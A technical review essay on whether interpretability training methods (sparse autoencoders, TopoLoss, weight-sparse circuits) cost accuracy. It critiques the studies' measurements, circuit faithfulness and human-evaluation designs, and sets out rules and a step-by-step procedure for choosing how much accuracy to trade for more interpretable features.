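An SAE may rebuild a network's activations accurately with few active units because the network's features are easy to separate, or because the network has learned less, leaving the SAE less to rebuild. In the extreme case, a network that represented only whether a photograph was light or dark would need just one SAE unit.

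This is a problem for the TopoLoss study, where accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in L0. Ranka and colleagues fitted a line that predicted L0 from accuracy and checked whether the three most strongly penalised networks fell below it. Two were below the line, by 54 and 37, and the third was 21 above it. On average, the three were 23 below the line, compared with a total fall in L0 of 140.

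Most of the fall might therefore come from the loss of accuracy. But the calculation may overstate the effect of accuracy, because the same three networks helped to set the slope of the line. A clearer test would be to stop the ordinary networks early, at the penalised networks' average accuracy of 59.6%, and fit SAEs to them. Ranka and colleagues leave an accuracy-matched comparison for future work.

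The practical value of the lower L0 is also doubtful. In an additional test with SAEs of 1,536 units, about 1,300 units were active at a time for the ordinary networks and 1,190 for the most strongly penalised ones, both too many for a person to read through.

The study's other scores give mixed evidence about whether the penalty helped. The patching ratio rose, but neuron selectivity barely changed. The selectivity of the SAE units rose only from 0.021 to 0.026, and none exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranka and colleagues conclude that neuron-level scores miss a real gain, because patching tests several neurons together. However, more influential neurons aren't necessarily easier to understand. The selectivity measure is based on image classes, so it could miss neurons that became cleaner detectors of textures or parts.

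Deletion tests can also favour weaker models. Researchers often use them to evaluate attribution maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter most to a prediction. They delete those pixels first and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) applied this test to vision transformers after pruning, which removes weights from a trained network. Pruned networks lost confidence faster, which would normally mean that their maps were better. But they also lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The map's advantage over random deletion was 0.18 for the ordinary network and only 0.01 for one with 90% of its weights removed. That network's accuracy had fallen from 83.7% to 61.5%.

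### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit is faithful if it performs a task in the same way as the complete model. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in weight-sparse language models than in dense ones, but the smallest circuit that does well on a task may not be faithful. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" rather than "she", and in another it had to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

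The main result mostly held up. In two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. In the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then ran four tests to check whether the circuits reflected the complete models.

One test used a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to learn, in which the next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But because the search can build a circuit for a nonsense task, finding a small circuit for a real task is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

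Switching nodes off can create behaviour that the complete model doesn't have. Suppose three nodes add 3, −2 and −1 to the score for a word. In the complete model they cancel out, but if the search switches off the second and third, the first raises the word's score by 3.

LayerNorm can add to the problem. Switching off nodes shrinks the activations, and LayerNorm scales them back up, so the few remaining nodes have more influence than they did in the complete model. When Drori froze the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

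Drori also compared parts of the circuits with the same parts of the complete models. In the pronoun task, an attention head in the complete model attended mainly to the name. In the circuit, it attended equally to every word, and this worked only because the remaining nodes carried almost no signal from the other words. In the question-mark task, one node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model. Someone who studied only the circuit would have misdescribed how both parts behave in the complete model.

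The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name, but the two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed the second rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The complete model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

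These tests don't directly measure how faithful Gao and colleagues' circuits are. Gao and colleagues froze disabled nodes at their average activations, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that using averages might have been more faithful, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six choices that vary between such experiments and can greatly change the scores.

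One commenter on the post reported that, in their own experiments, setting nodes to zero had generally produced larger circuits, not smaller ones. Another proposed a stricter test, in which an algorithm searches for disabled nodes that make the circuit fail when they are switched back on. A circuit that works only because certain nodes were disabled should fail this test.

Drori criticizes the search, but doesn't show that weight-sparse training itself fails. Gao and colleagues also used one of their circuits to predict a mistake on long lists, and this remains good evidence because they checked the prediction in the complete model.

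Other tools for tracing a model's computation can be unfaithful too. A cross-layer transcoder replaces a model's feedforward layers with sparse units that can write directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this in a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, the explanation might show A causing C directly. This explanation would match the model's normal behaviour, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect changing B to have no effect on C.

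Even when circuits are equally faithful, the result can depend on whether the researcher counts weights or nodes. Zhang looked for circuits that reproduced a vision transformer's decisions about 100 image classes, limited LayerNorm's scaling, and compared circuits that matched their own networks equally well. When 70% of the network's weights were removed, the pruned network's circuits contained about a third as many weights as the ordinary network's, but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.8% of the total, compared with 15.0%). Pruning had removed weights throughout the network without making its decisions depend on fewer nodes.

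Zhang pruned the networks after training, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on models trained to be sparse. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most comparisons with weight-sparse models. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights may let a network organise its computation around them, whereas later pruning only removes weights from a computation organised without that constraint.

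### Asking people

Human judgement seems the most direct measure, but the design of the task can distort it. In a common test, people see images that strongly activate a unit and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it more. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried little information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably by working out what the unit did not respond to. In an earlier study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, so the ResNet-50 was rated as more interpretable. Measured against these baselines, the vision transformer does better, with a gain of about 26 percentage points compared with 23 for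 the ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut and used them to compare six vision transformers. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed quality checks. The features were SAE units from each model's final representation, chosen because they mattered to a classifier's predictions. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it.

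In the first task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Clicking on the most active point scored 100, and a point with average activity scored 50. Between these, the score rose with the share of the image that was less active than the chosen point. For example, if 70% of an image is less active than average, clicking on a point that is more active than 94% of the image would score 50 + 50 × (94 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 90.

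In the second task, participants described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the images, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were:

| Model | Location score | Match with images | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
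| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People felt surest about DINOv2's features but located them least accurately and agreed least about what they were, so confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy. The measured match with images depends on an encoder, as MonoScore does, although six other encoders gave similar rankings. The study also tested SAE units, so a low score could partly reflect a poor fit between the SAE and the model.

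None of the three measures correlated significantly with the models' performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or grouping parts of the same object. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent, and that the gap between the supervised ViT-B and the newer models does not reflect a trade-off between the two.

Six models are too few to establish this. A correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to reach the usual 5% significance level. All six correlations with classification and region performance were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, as they would be under a trade-off. The correlations with grouping were close to zero. These results are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

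Even a correlation of exactly zero between accuracy and location score wouldn't show that an interpretability objective doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose three ordinary networks, each trained in a different way, have accuracies of 80%, 84% and 88% and location scores of 70, 60 and 70, which gives a correlation of zero. Adding an interpretability penalty to each could still lower its accuracy by one point and raise its location score by 10. As with Steerling-8B, detecting this would require comparing otherwise identical models.

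The comparison still shows that a capable model can have features that people locate relatively well. DINOv3 was among the most capable of the six models, yet people located its features almost as well as those of the small supervised model. Its training encourages features that are active in small regions of an image, and models with more local features generally had higher location scores (a correlation of 0.91). An objective that rewards local features is therefore worth testing, but Colin and colleagues say that only a direct experiment could show whether it reduces performance.

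### Whether better features are useful

People usually want to understand a network so that they can predict its behaviour, find its faults or change it. A feature can score well on every measure described so far and still not help with any of these. For example, someone might describe a wheel detector perfectly but be unable to predict when the network will mistake a tractor for a lorry.

The deletion test by Filus and Pokuciński comes closer to measuring usefulness. Deletions in more monosemantic SAEs could lower a probe's accuracy further. When they deleted a single unit, MonoScore predicted the size of the drop better for DINOv3 and BLIP2, while the score without an encoder predicted it better for CLIP. But they measured accuracy only on the chosen class, so a deletion that lowers accuracy on goldfish from 90% to 10% could be a precise edit that barely affects other classes or a useless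 one that makes accuracy collapse on them too. The deletions also changed only the information available to the probe and left the original encoder's behavior unchanged.

Zhang tested whether circuits could guide a repair. Pruning a network to 70% sparsity without retraining reduced its accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring the weights in each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability given to the correct class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Zhang also found that another way of choosing the weights appeared to help because it made the network predict the class for images of other things.

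These circuits came from an ordinary network and typically had more than 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read. A circuit can therefore help locate a fault without being easy to understand. This repair also needed the original weights, which someone fixing a fault in a newly trained network wouldn't have.

The MonoLoss and TopoLoss experiments compared task performance with scores for features or groups of neurons, but didn't test whether the changes helped anyone use the network. Colin and colleagues tested whether people understood features, but not what they could do with that understanding.

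A team could test usefulness by planting a known fault. For example, it could add a small logo to most of the training photographs of ambulances, so that both the ordinary network and the interpretable one learn to rely on it. Two groups of engineers would then each take one network and spend the same amount of time looking for the cause of that network's mistakes. If 15 of 20 engineers found the logo with the interpretable network and 6 of 20 found it with the ordinary one, the team could compare this benefit directly with the half-point drop in accuracy.

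## Deciding whether the exchange is worth it

After measuring the drop in accuracy and the gain in feature quality at several penalty weights, a team still needs a rule for choosing a network. Reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same measurements.

### Four ways to choose

These invented networks are all on the trade-off frontier:

| Network | Accuracy | Feature-quality score |
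|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 80.0% | 0.30 |
| Weak penalty | 79.0% | 0.40 |
| Strong penalty | 76.0% | 0.80 |

The simplest rule is to add the accuracy and the score, but the ranking then depends on the units. With accuracy in percentage points, the network with no penalty has a higher total than the one with the strong penalty, 80.3 to 76.8. If the team writes the scores as percentages too, the network with the strong penalty has the higher total, 156 to 110. Multiplying the score by a weight w doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how many points of accuracy a rise of 0.1 in the score is worth.

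The weak penalty doesn't rank first at any value of w, because it ranks above no penalty only if w is above 10 and above the strong penalty only if w is below 7.5. A sweep of λ can leave the same gap in a frontier, but here the network already exists and the rule for choosing excludes it. The weak penalty could still be the best choice for a team that can accept losing one point of accuracy but not four.

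A team can avoid converting between accuracy and interpretability by deciding how many points of accuracy it is willing to lose, then choosing the network with the highest interpretability score within that limit. With a limit of 1.5 points, it would choose the weak penalty. But a small change in the limit can change the choice, since the team would choose the weak penalty at 3.9 points and the strong one at 4.0. The rule can also waste accuracy. If another network had an accuracy of 78.6% and a score of 0.41, the team would give up a further 0.4 points of accuracy to raise the score by 0.01.

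Some people instead look for the bend in the frontier, where further gains in interpretability start to lower accuracy much more. One method rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, draws a straight line between the two ends of the frontier and picks the network furthest from the line. Suppose three penalties lower accuracy by 0.2, 1 and 4 points and raise the interpretability score by 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. The method picks the network with the 1-point drop. If the team had never tried the strongest penalty, it would have picked the one with the 0.2-point drop. The choice can therefore depend on a network that nobody intends to use. The bend can also fall at a larger drop in accuracy than the team can accept.

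The most direct rule estimates what the features will be worth to the people who use them. For a team that wants to find faults, the net value is roughly

q·d·H − N·e·c

where q is the chance that the network has a serious fault, d is how much the interpretable features raise the chance of finding it, and H is the harm that finding it would prevent. On the other side, N is the number of times people use the network, e is the rise in its error rate and c is the cost of an error.

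In the earlier example with the planted logo, 15 of 20 engineers found the fault with the interpretable network and 6 of 20 with the ordinary one, so d is 0.45. Suppose a serious fault would cause £200,000 of harm, the network labels a million photographs, and each mistake costs £1. A half-point drop in accuracy then costs £5,000. If the chance of a serious fault is 10%, the better features are worth £9,000 and the exchange is worth it. If the chance is 2%, they are worth only £1,800 and it isn't. The exchange breaks even when the chance is about 5.6%.

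Most of these inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows which guess matters. It also requires a measure of usefulness, such as the engineers' success rate. An increase in MonoScore can't replace that measure unless someone has shown what the increase helps people do.

### Choosing a penalty weight for TopoLoss

In the TopoLoss experiments, which penalised differences between neighbouring neurons, the choice of penalty weight determined whether accuracy fell. A weight of 0.1 raised the patching ratio from 1.68 to 2.27, with average accuracy at 61.4%, compared with 61.2% without the penalty. Increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 raised the ratio by about as much again, to 2.79, but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

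A team willing to lose up to 1 point of accuracy would choose a penalty weight of 0.1. A team willing to lose up to 2 points would choose 1.0, which gives accuracy 1.6 points below that of the unpenalised networks. A team using a weighted sum would choose 1.0 only if it valued a rise of 0.1 in the patching ratio at 0.35 points of accuracy or more. The trade-off curve bends at a weight of 0.1, but three weights are too few to locate the bend well, and a weight of 0.3 might be better than either. Nobody can calculate the expected value yet, because nobody has tested what people can do with a higher patching ratio.

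The differences between training runs limit all of these conclusions. Ranka and colleagues trained three networks at each weight, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.5 points without the penalty, 0.2 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.5 at 1.0. If the runs vary normally and by similar amounts at each weight, the approximate 95% intervals are:

| Comparison | Average drop in accuracy | 95% interval |
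|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | −0.2 points | −1.1 to 0.7 |
| 0.1 to 1.0 | 1.8 points | 0.9 to 2.7 |
| 0 to 1.0 | 1.6 points | 0.5 to 2.7 |

The weight of 0.1 might therefore lower accuracy by as much as 0.7 points, which would still meet a non-inferiority margin of 1 point. The weight of 1.0 doesn't meet a margin of 2 points, even though its average drop is smaller than that. These intervals also leave out the sampling error from using only 5,000 validation images.

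The gain is less certain than the drop. The comparison between training runs gave p = 0.082 for the rise at a penalty weight of 1.0, and the paper reports no such comparison for 0.1. When the researchers measured a single class at 1.0, the ratios for the three networks were 3.77, 2.36 and 2.22. Averaging over 20 classes narrowed the range to 2.53 to 2.97, but that spread of 0.44 is still almost as large as the 0.52 difference between the ratios at the two penalty weights.

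On this evidence, 0.1 is the better provisional choice, mainly because a team would probably lose little if the gain turned out to be noise. Ranka and colleagues call the 1.6-point drop at 1.0 modest, but whether it is depends on what the network is for.

### Why one threshold doesn't fit every task

A one-point drop in accuracy from 98% raises the share of mistakes from 2% to 3%, a 50% increase. The same drop from 60% raises it from 40% to 41%, a 2.5% increase. A team that allowed at most a one-point drop on every task might accept far too many new mistakes on the first task and reject a trivial change on the second.

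Limiting the relative increase in mistakes creates the opposite problem. A 10% limit would allow accuracy to fall from 98% to only 97.8%, but from 60% to 56%. On a yes-or-no task, where guessing scores 50%, the second drop removes 40% of the network's advantage over guessing.

Chance-corrected accuracy takes guessing into account:

(accuracy − chance) / (100% − chance)

Accuracy can be corrected for chance by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, then dividing by the gap between random guessing and perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.2 on a yes-or-no task with equally common answers and almost 0.6 on a task with 1,000 classes. A drop from 60% to 59% removes 10% of the corrected accuracy in the first case and 1.7% in the second.

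The choice of unit can change which of two accuracy drops looks smaller. Suppose a company can afford to make only one of two yes-or-no classifiers interpretable. One detects blurred photographs, and its accuracy would fall from 98% to 97%. The other predicts whether customers will return a product, and its accuracy would fall from 60% to 58.5%.

| Measure of the drop | Blur detector | Return predictor | Smaller drop |
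|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 1.0 | 1.5 | Blur detector |
| Increase in mistakes | 50% | 3.75% | Return predictor |
| Chance-corrected accuracy lost | 2.1% | 15% | Blur detector |
| Training compute lost | 56% | 71% | Blur detector |

The last row assumes that doubling the training compute reduces the blur detector's mistakes by 29% and the return predictor's by 2%. More precisely, it assumes that the error rate is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the compute and a is 0.5 for the blur detector and 0.03 for the return predictor. With an a of 0.05, the return predictor would lose only 52% of its compute, and the last row would favour it instead.

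Raw points are the right unit when all mistakes are about equally serious, because multiplying them by the number of uses gives the number of extra mistakes. The relative increase in errors matters more when people have planned around the existing error rate. If the company employs two people to correct the blur detector's mistakes, it would now need three. Chance-corrected accuracy is useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes, and lost compute is useful to a laboratory deciding how to spend its training budget.

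### The same constraint on different models

The same interpretability objective can help one model and harm another, even on the same tasks. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. A vision encoder turns an image into a list of activations, one for each patch of the image, and a linear layer called a projector translates the list into a form that a language model can process alongside text.

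The researchers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. They added a penalty for the error SAEs make when reconstructing image activations inside the language model. These SAEs had learned from text, and their units already had labels. If the penalty works, a patch that shows a dog should activate a unit labeled something like "dog", so nobody has to train and label new SAEs for images.

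The researchers also varied how many of the language model's layers the penalty covered. To measure the gain in interpretability, they took the three most active units at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. The share of successes generally rose as they constrained more layers, but constraining all 26 gave a slightly lower share than the best setting, mainly because of the last layers. Task performance stayed closest to the unconstrained model's when they constrained only the first five layers.

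They ran this sweep on one combination, the encoder DINOv2 with the language model Gemma-2-2B, then used five layers for every other combination. To compare task performance in the sweep, they put four benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged them. Applying their formula to the benchmark scores that they published for each combination gives these changes, in points:

| Language model | CLIP | DINOv2 | I-JEPA |
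|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −3.2 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −4.9 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.3 | +6.9 | +4.4 |

The combination the researchers used to choose the five layers lost almost nothing, but changing only its encoder to I-JEPA cut performance by 5.1 points. With Llama, performance improved for all three encoders. On GQA, a test of questions about images, the score rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama with DINOv2 and fell from 49.6% to 44.2% for Gemma-2-9B with CLIP.

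Kravets and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as a useful regulariser for some larger models. The Llama baseline may also have been unusually weak. Without the constraint, Llama with DINOv2 scored lower on GQA than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B with the same encoder (41.0% compared with 43.5%). The text SAEs also reconstructed Llama's image activations poorly at every layer, whereas for the Gemma models reconstruction improved in the later layers. The constraint may therefore have corrected a problem that better ordinary training could also have fixed. The paper gives only one score for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

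The average is also a weighted sum with arbitrary units. The researchers divided scores on one benchmark, MME, by its maximum of 2,800 to put them on the common scale. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B, the change of −0.1 combines drops of 3.4 points on MME and 1.4 on GQA with gains of 1.9 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.4 on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't there. The POPE figure is an F1 score, which the researchers chose because they thought it penalised such claims better. If they had used POPE's accuracy instead, the average would have fallen by 0.8 points rather than 0.1.

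Adjusting a penalty's coefficient for the size of a network's weights may not make the penalty transfer between models either. Ranka and colleagues tried this with TopoLoss on their smaller transformer, whose weights were about 1.6 times as large as those of the main network. Since the penalty depends on squared weights, a coefficient of 0.38 should have applied the same pressure as 1.0 did in the main network. L0 changed roughly as they expected, but the patching ratio was 1.11, lower than the 1.19 without any penalty. They trained only one network at each setting, but the best λ for MonoLoss also differed between datasets. Together, these results are a reason to repeat the sweep for each task and model.

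### What an ordinary network already offers

A team should credit an interpretability objective only with the improvement over what existing tools achieve on an ordinary network. Suppose the feature-quality score is 0.60 for an ordinary network's neurons, 0.80 for an SAE on that network, and 0.85 for an interpretable network's neurons. The objective's gain is 0.05, the difference from the SAE's score, rather than 0.25, the difference from the ordinary neurons' score. The team should also try the SAE on the interpretable network, since a score of 0.90 would raise the gain to 0.10.

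The image experiments by Kravets and colleagues show how much this can matter. They tested whether adding or subtracting an SAE direction at selected patches could change what the model reported there, for example from a cat to a dog. A language model scored each of 100 edits as 0 for failure, 1 if the edit worked but the description also included invented details, and 2 for a clean success. The average scores with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B were:

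| Method | Removing an object | Replacing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Best SAE trained on a vision encoder | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| With the constraint | 1.43 | 1.46 |

The constraint improves the replacement score by 1.40 over the same model without it, and by 0.47 over the best tool that someone could apply without retraining the projector. Some of that 0.47 may come from the encoder, since the vision SAEs used CLIP rather than DINOv2. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, someone who wanted to edit images in this way would have been better off without the constraint, which lowered the replacement score from 0.38 to 0.18 and average task performance by 3.2 points.

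For language models, ordinary neurons can be a strong baseline. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE units in the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are". They looked for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's preference for the right verb when they froze all other units of the same kind at their average activations. They also checked that freezing the chosen units removed the preference.

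Earlier comparisons often made neurons look worse by measuring a feedforward layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers closed the rest of the gap by ranking neurons better. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between a singular and a plural version of a sentence by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb. They made this estimate by treating the model's nonlinear operations as fixed for that sentence. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect results, and the circuits were as sparse as those made from SAE units.

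In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

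Arora and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new sparse dictionary should compare it with neurons. The same argument applies to interpretability training. Neurons are a particularly demanding baseline because, unlike an SAE, they have no reconstruction error. But the researchers acknowledge that a circuit of 200 neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Their results also don't invalidate the 16-fold reduction in circuit size that Gao and colleagues found in weight-sparse models, because that study counted connections throughout the model, including in attention layers, and used different tasks.

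Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) challenge sparse pretraining more directly in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They replace each weight matrix W in an already trained dense model with a product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B connects to only a few inputs and outputs, which is also what makes weight-sparse models easier to trace.

When all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small were replaced, the errors built up and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero weights, without adding any connections, reduced the loss to 3.44, close to the 3.45 reached by a model of the same kind trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The replacement method used 20.6 million tokens, about 0.7% of the 2.9 billion used for sparse pretraining. This excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the dense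 model already exists.

The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks, comparing numbers and choosing a gendered pronoun. On two others, removing the supposed circuit from the sparse-pretrained model barely reduced its performance or improved it, while the circuits from the converted model passed this test. But Yan and colleagues trained the sparse model themselves, and only about 68% of its weights were zero, far fewer than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Sparse pretraining may have a larger advantage when almost all the weights are zero. The converted model also only approximates the original GPT-2, so an explanation of one may not fully apply to the other.

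### How large a drop should anyone accept?

One view is that the loss of accuracy must be close to zero, because developers won't adopt a method that makes their products noticeably worse or more expensive. A developer bears the whole loss from a less accurate model, while many of the benefits of understanding it may go to other people. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) takes a milder version of this view. It describes dense models as fundamentally more efficient to deploy, and suggests that more efficient ways to train for interpretability might be easier to put into production.

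Requiring no loss in performance is also risky. The LayerNorm that restored the SoLU models' performance may also have let them keep some features in superposition. A team under pressure to meet this requirement might similarly choose a method that improves the feature-quality score but leaves much of the network as hard to understand as before.

High stakes favour interpretability only when hidden faults pose more danger than the extra mistakes of a less accurate model. In the earlier calculation, raising the harm from a hidden fault from £200,000 to £2 million lowers the break-even chance of a fault from 5.6% to 0.56%. But high stakes often make ordinary mistakes more harmful too, and if each mistake also costs ten times as much, the break-even chance returns to 5.6%. A less accurate medical classifier, for example, could harm more patients through its extra mistakes than its readable features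 would protect.

Gao and colleagues come closest to this view. For narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals, they suggest training a sparse model only on text that involves the behaviour and using bridges to connect it to a frontier model. The result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. People would still use the dense frontier model, so the approach would require much more compute but would not reduce accuracy.

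The same researchers also argue that interpretable models can be useful even if nobody deploys them. They would like to build a series of sparse models for study, with capabilities up to those of GPT-3, and use the circuits they find to guide what they look for in frontier models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim similarly think weight-sparse transformers can be used now to develop tools that could later work on dense models.

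For a model that exists only for study, lower accuracy doesn't harm any users, so the decision depends on the compute required and the chance that the findings apply to other models. There is some early evidence that they do, since Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models mostly had trouble predicting the same tokens. But they also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Sparse models also need extra compute, which is affordable for a tiny model but would be very expensive at the level of GPT-3.

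These positions apply to different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company choosing a model for millions of customers has good reason to insist on a small drop in accuracy, while a research group studying a small model can accept a drop that would make the model useless as a product.

### A procedure

A team can make most of the decision before it has any results to argue about:

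1. **Set the limits.** Decide what people will use the features for, then write down the largest acceptable drop and the smallest worthwhile gain for each task. For the image classifier, these might be a drop of 1 point and at least 5 more engineers in 20 finding a planted fault.
2. **Test the ordinary network.** Apply the best available tools to it, including an SAE and a direct analysis of its neurons. If they already meet the need, there is no reason to accept any drop.
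3. **Sweep λ on each task.** Use validation data, several seeds at each value, and equal tuning for the ordinary network.
4. **Apply the limits.** Keep a value of λ only if the whole confidence interval for the drop is below the margin and the whole interval for the gain is above the minimum. If several values pass, choose the one with the highest expected value, or the one with the smallest drop if nobody can estimate the value.
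5. **Check linear probes.** Use them to confirm that the network has kept the information that later users will need.
6. **Confirm the choice on new tasks.** Test the chosen network on data and tasks that played no part in choosing λ, and measure the gain there as well as the drop. Kravets and colleagues did this for their gain by testing 500 sketches, paintings and other images unlike most of the training data, and the share of images with a matching label fell only from 0.63 to 0.58. If the network fails this test, the team should keep the ordinary one or start again with fresh test data.
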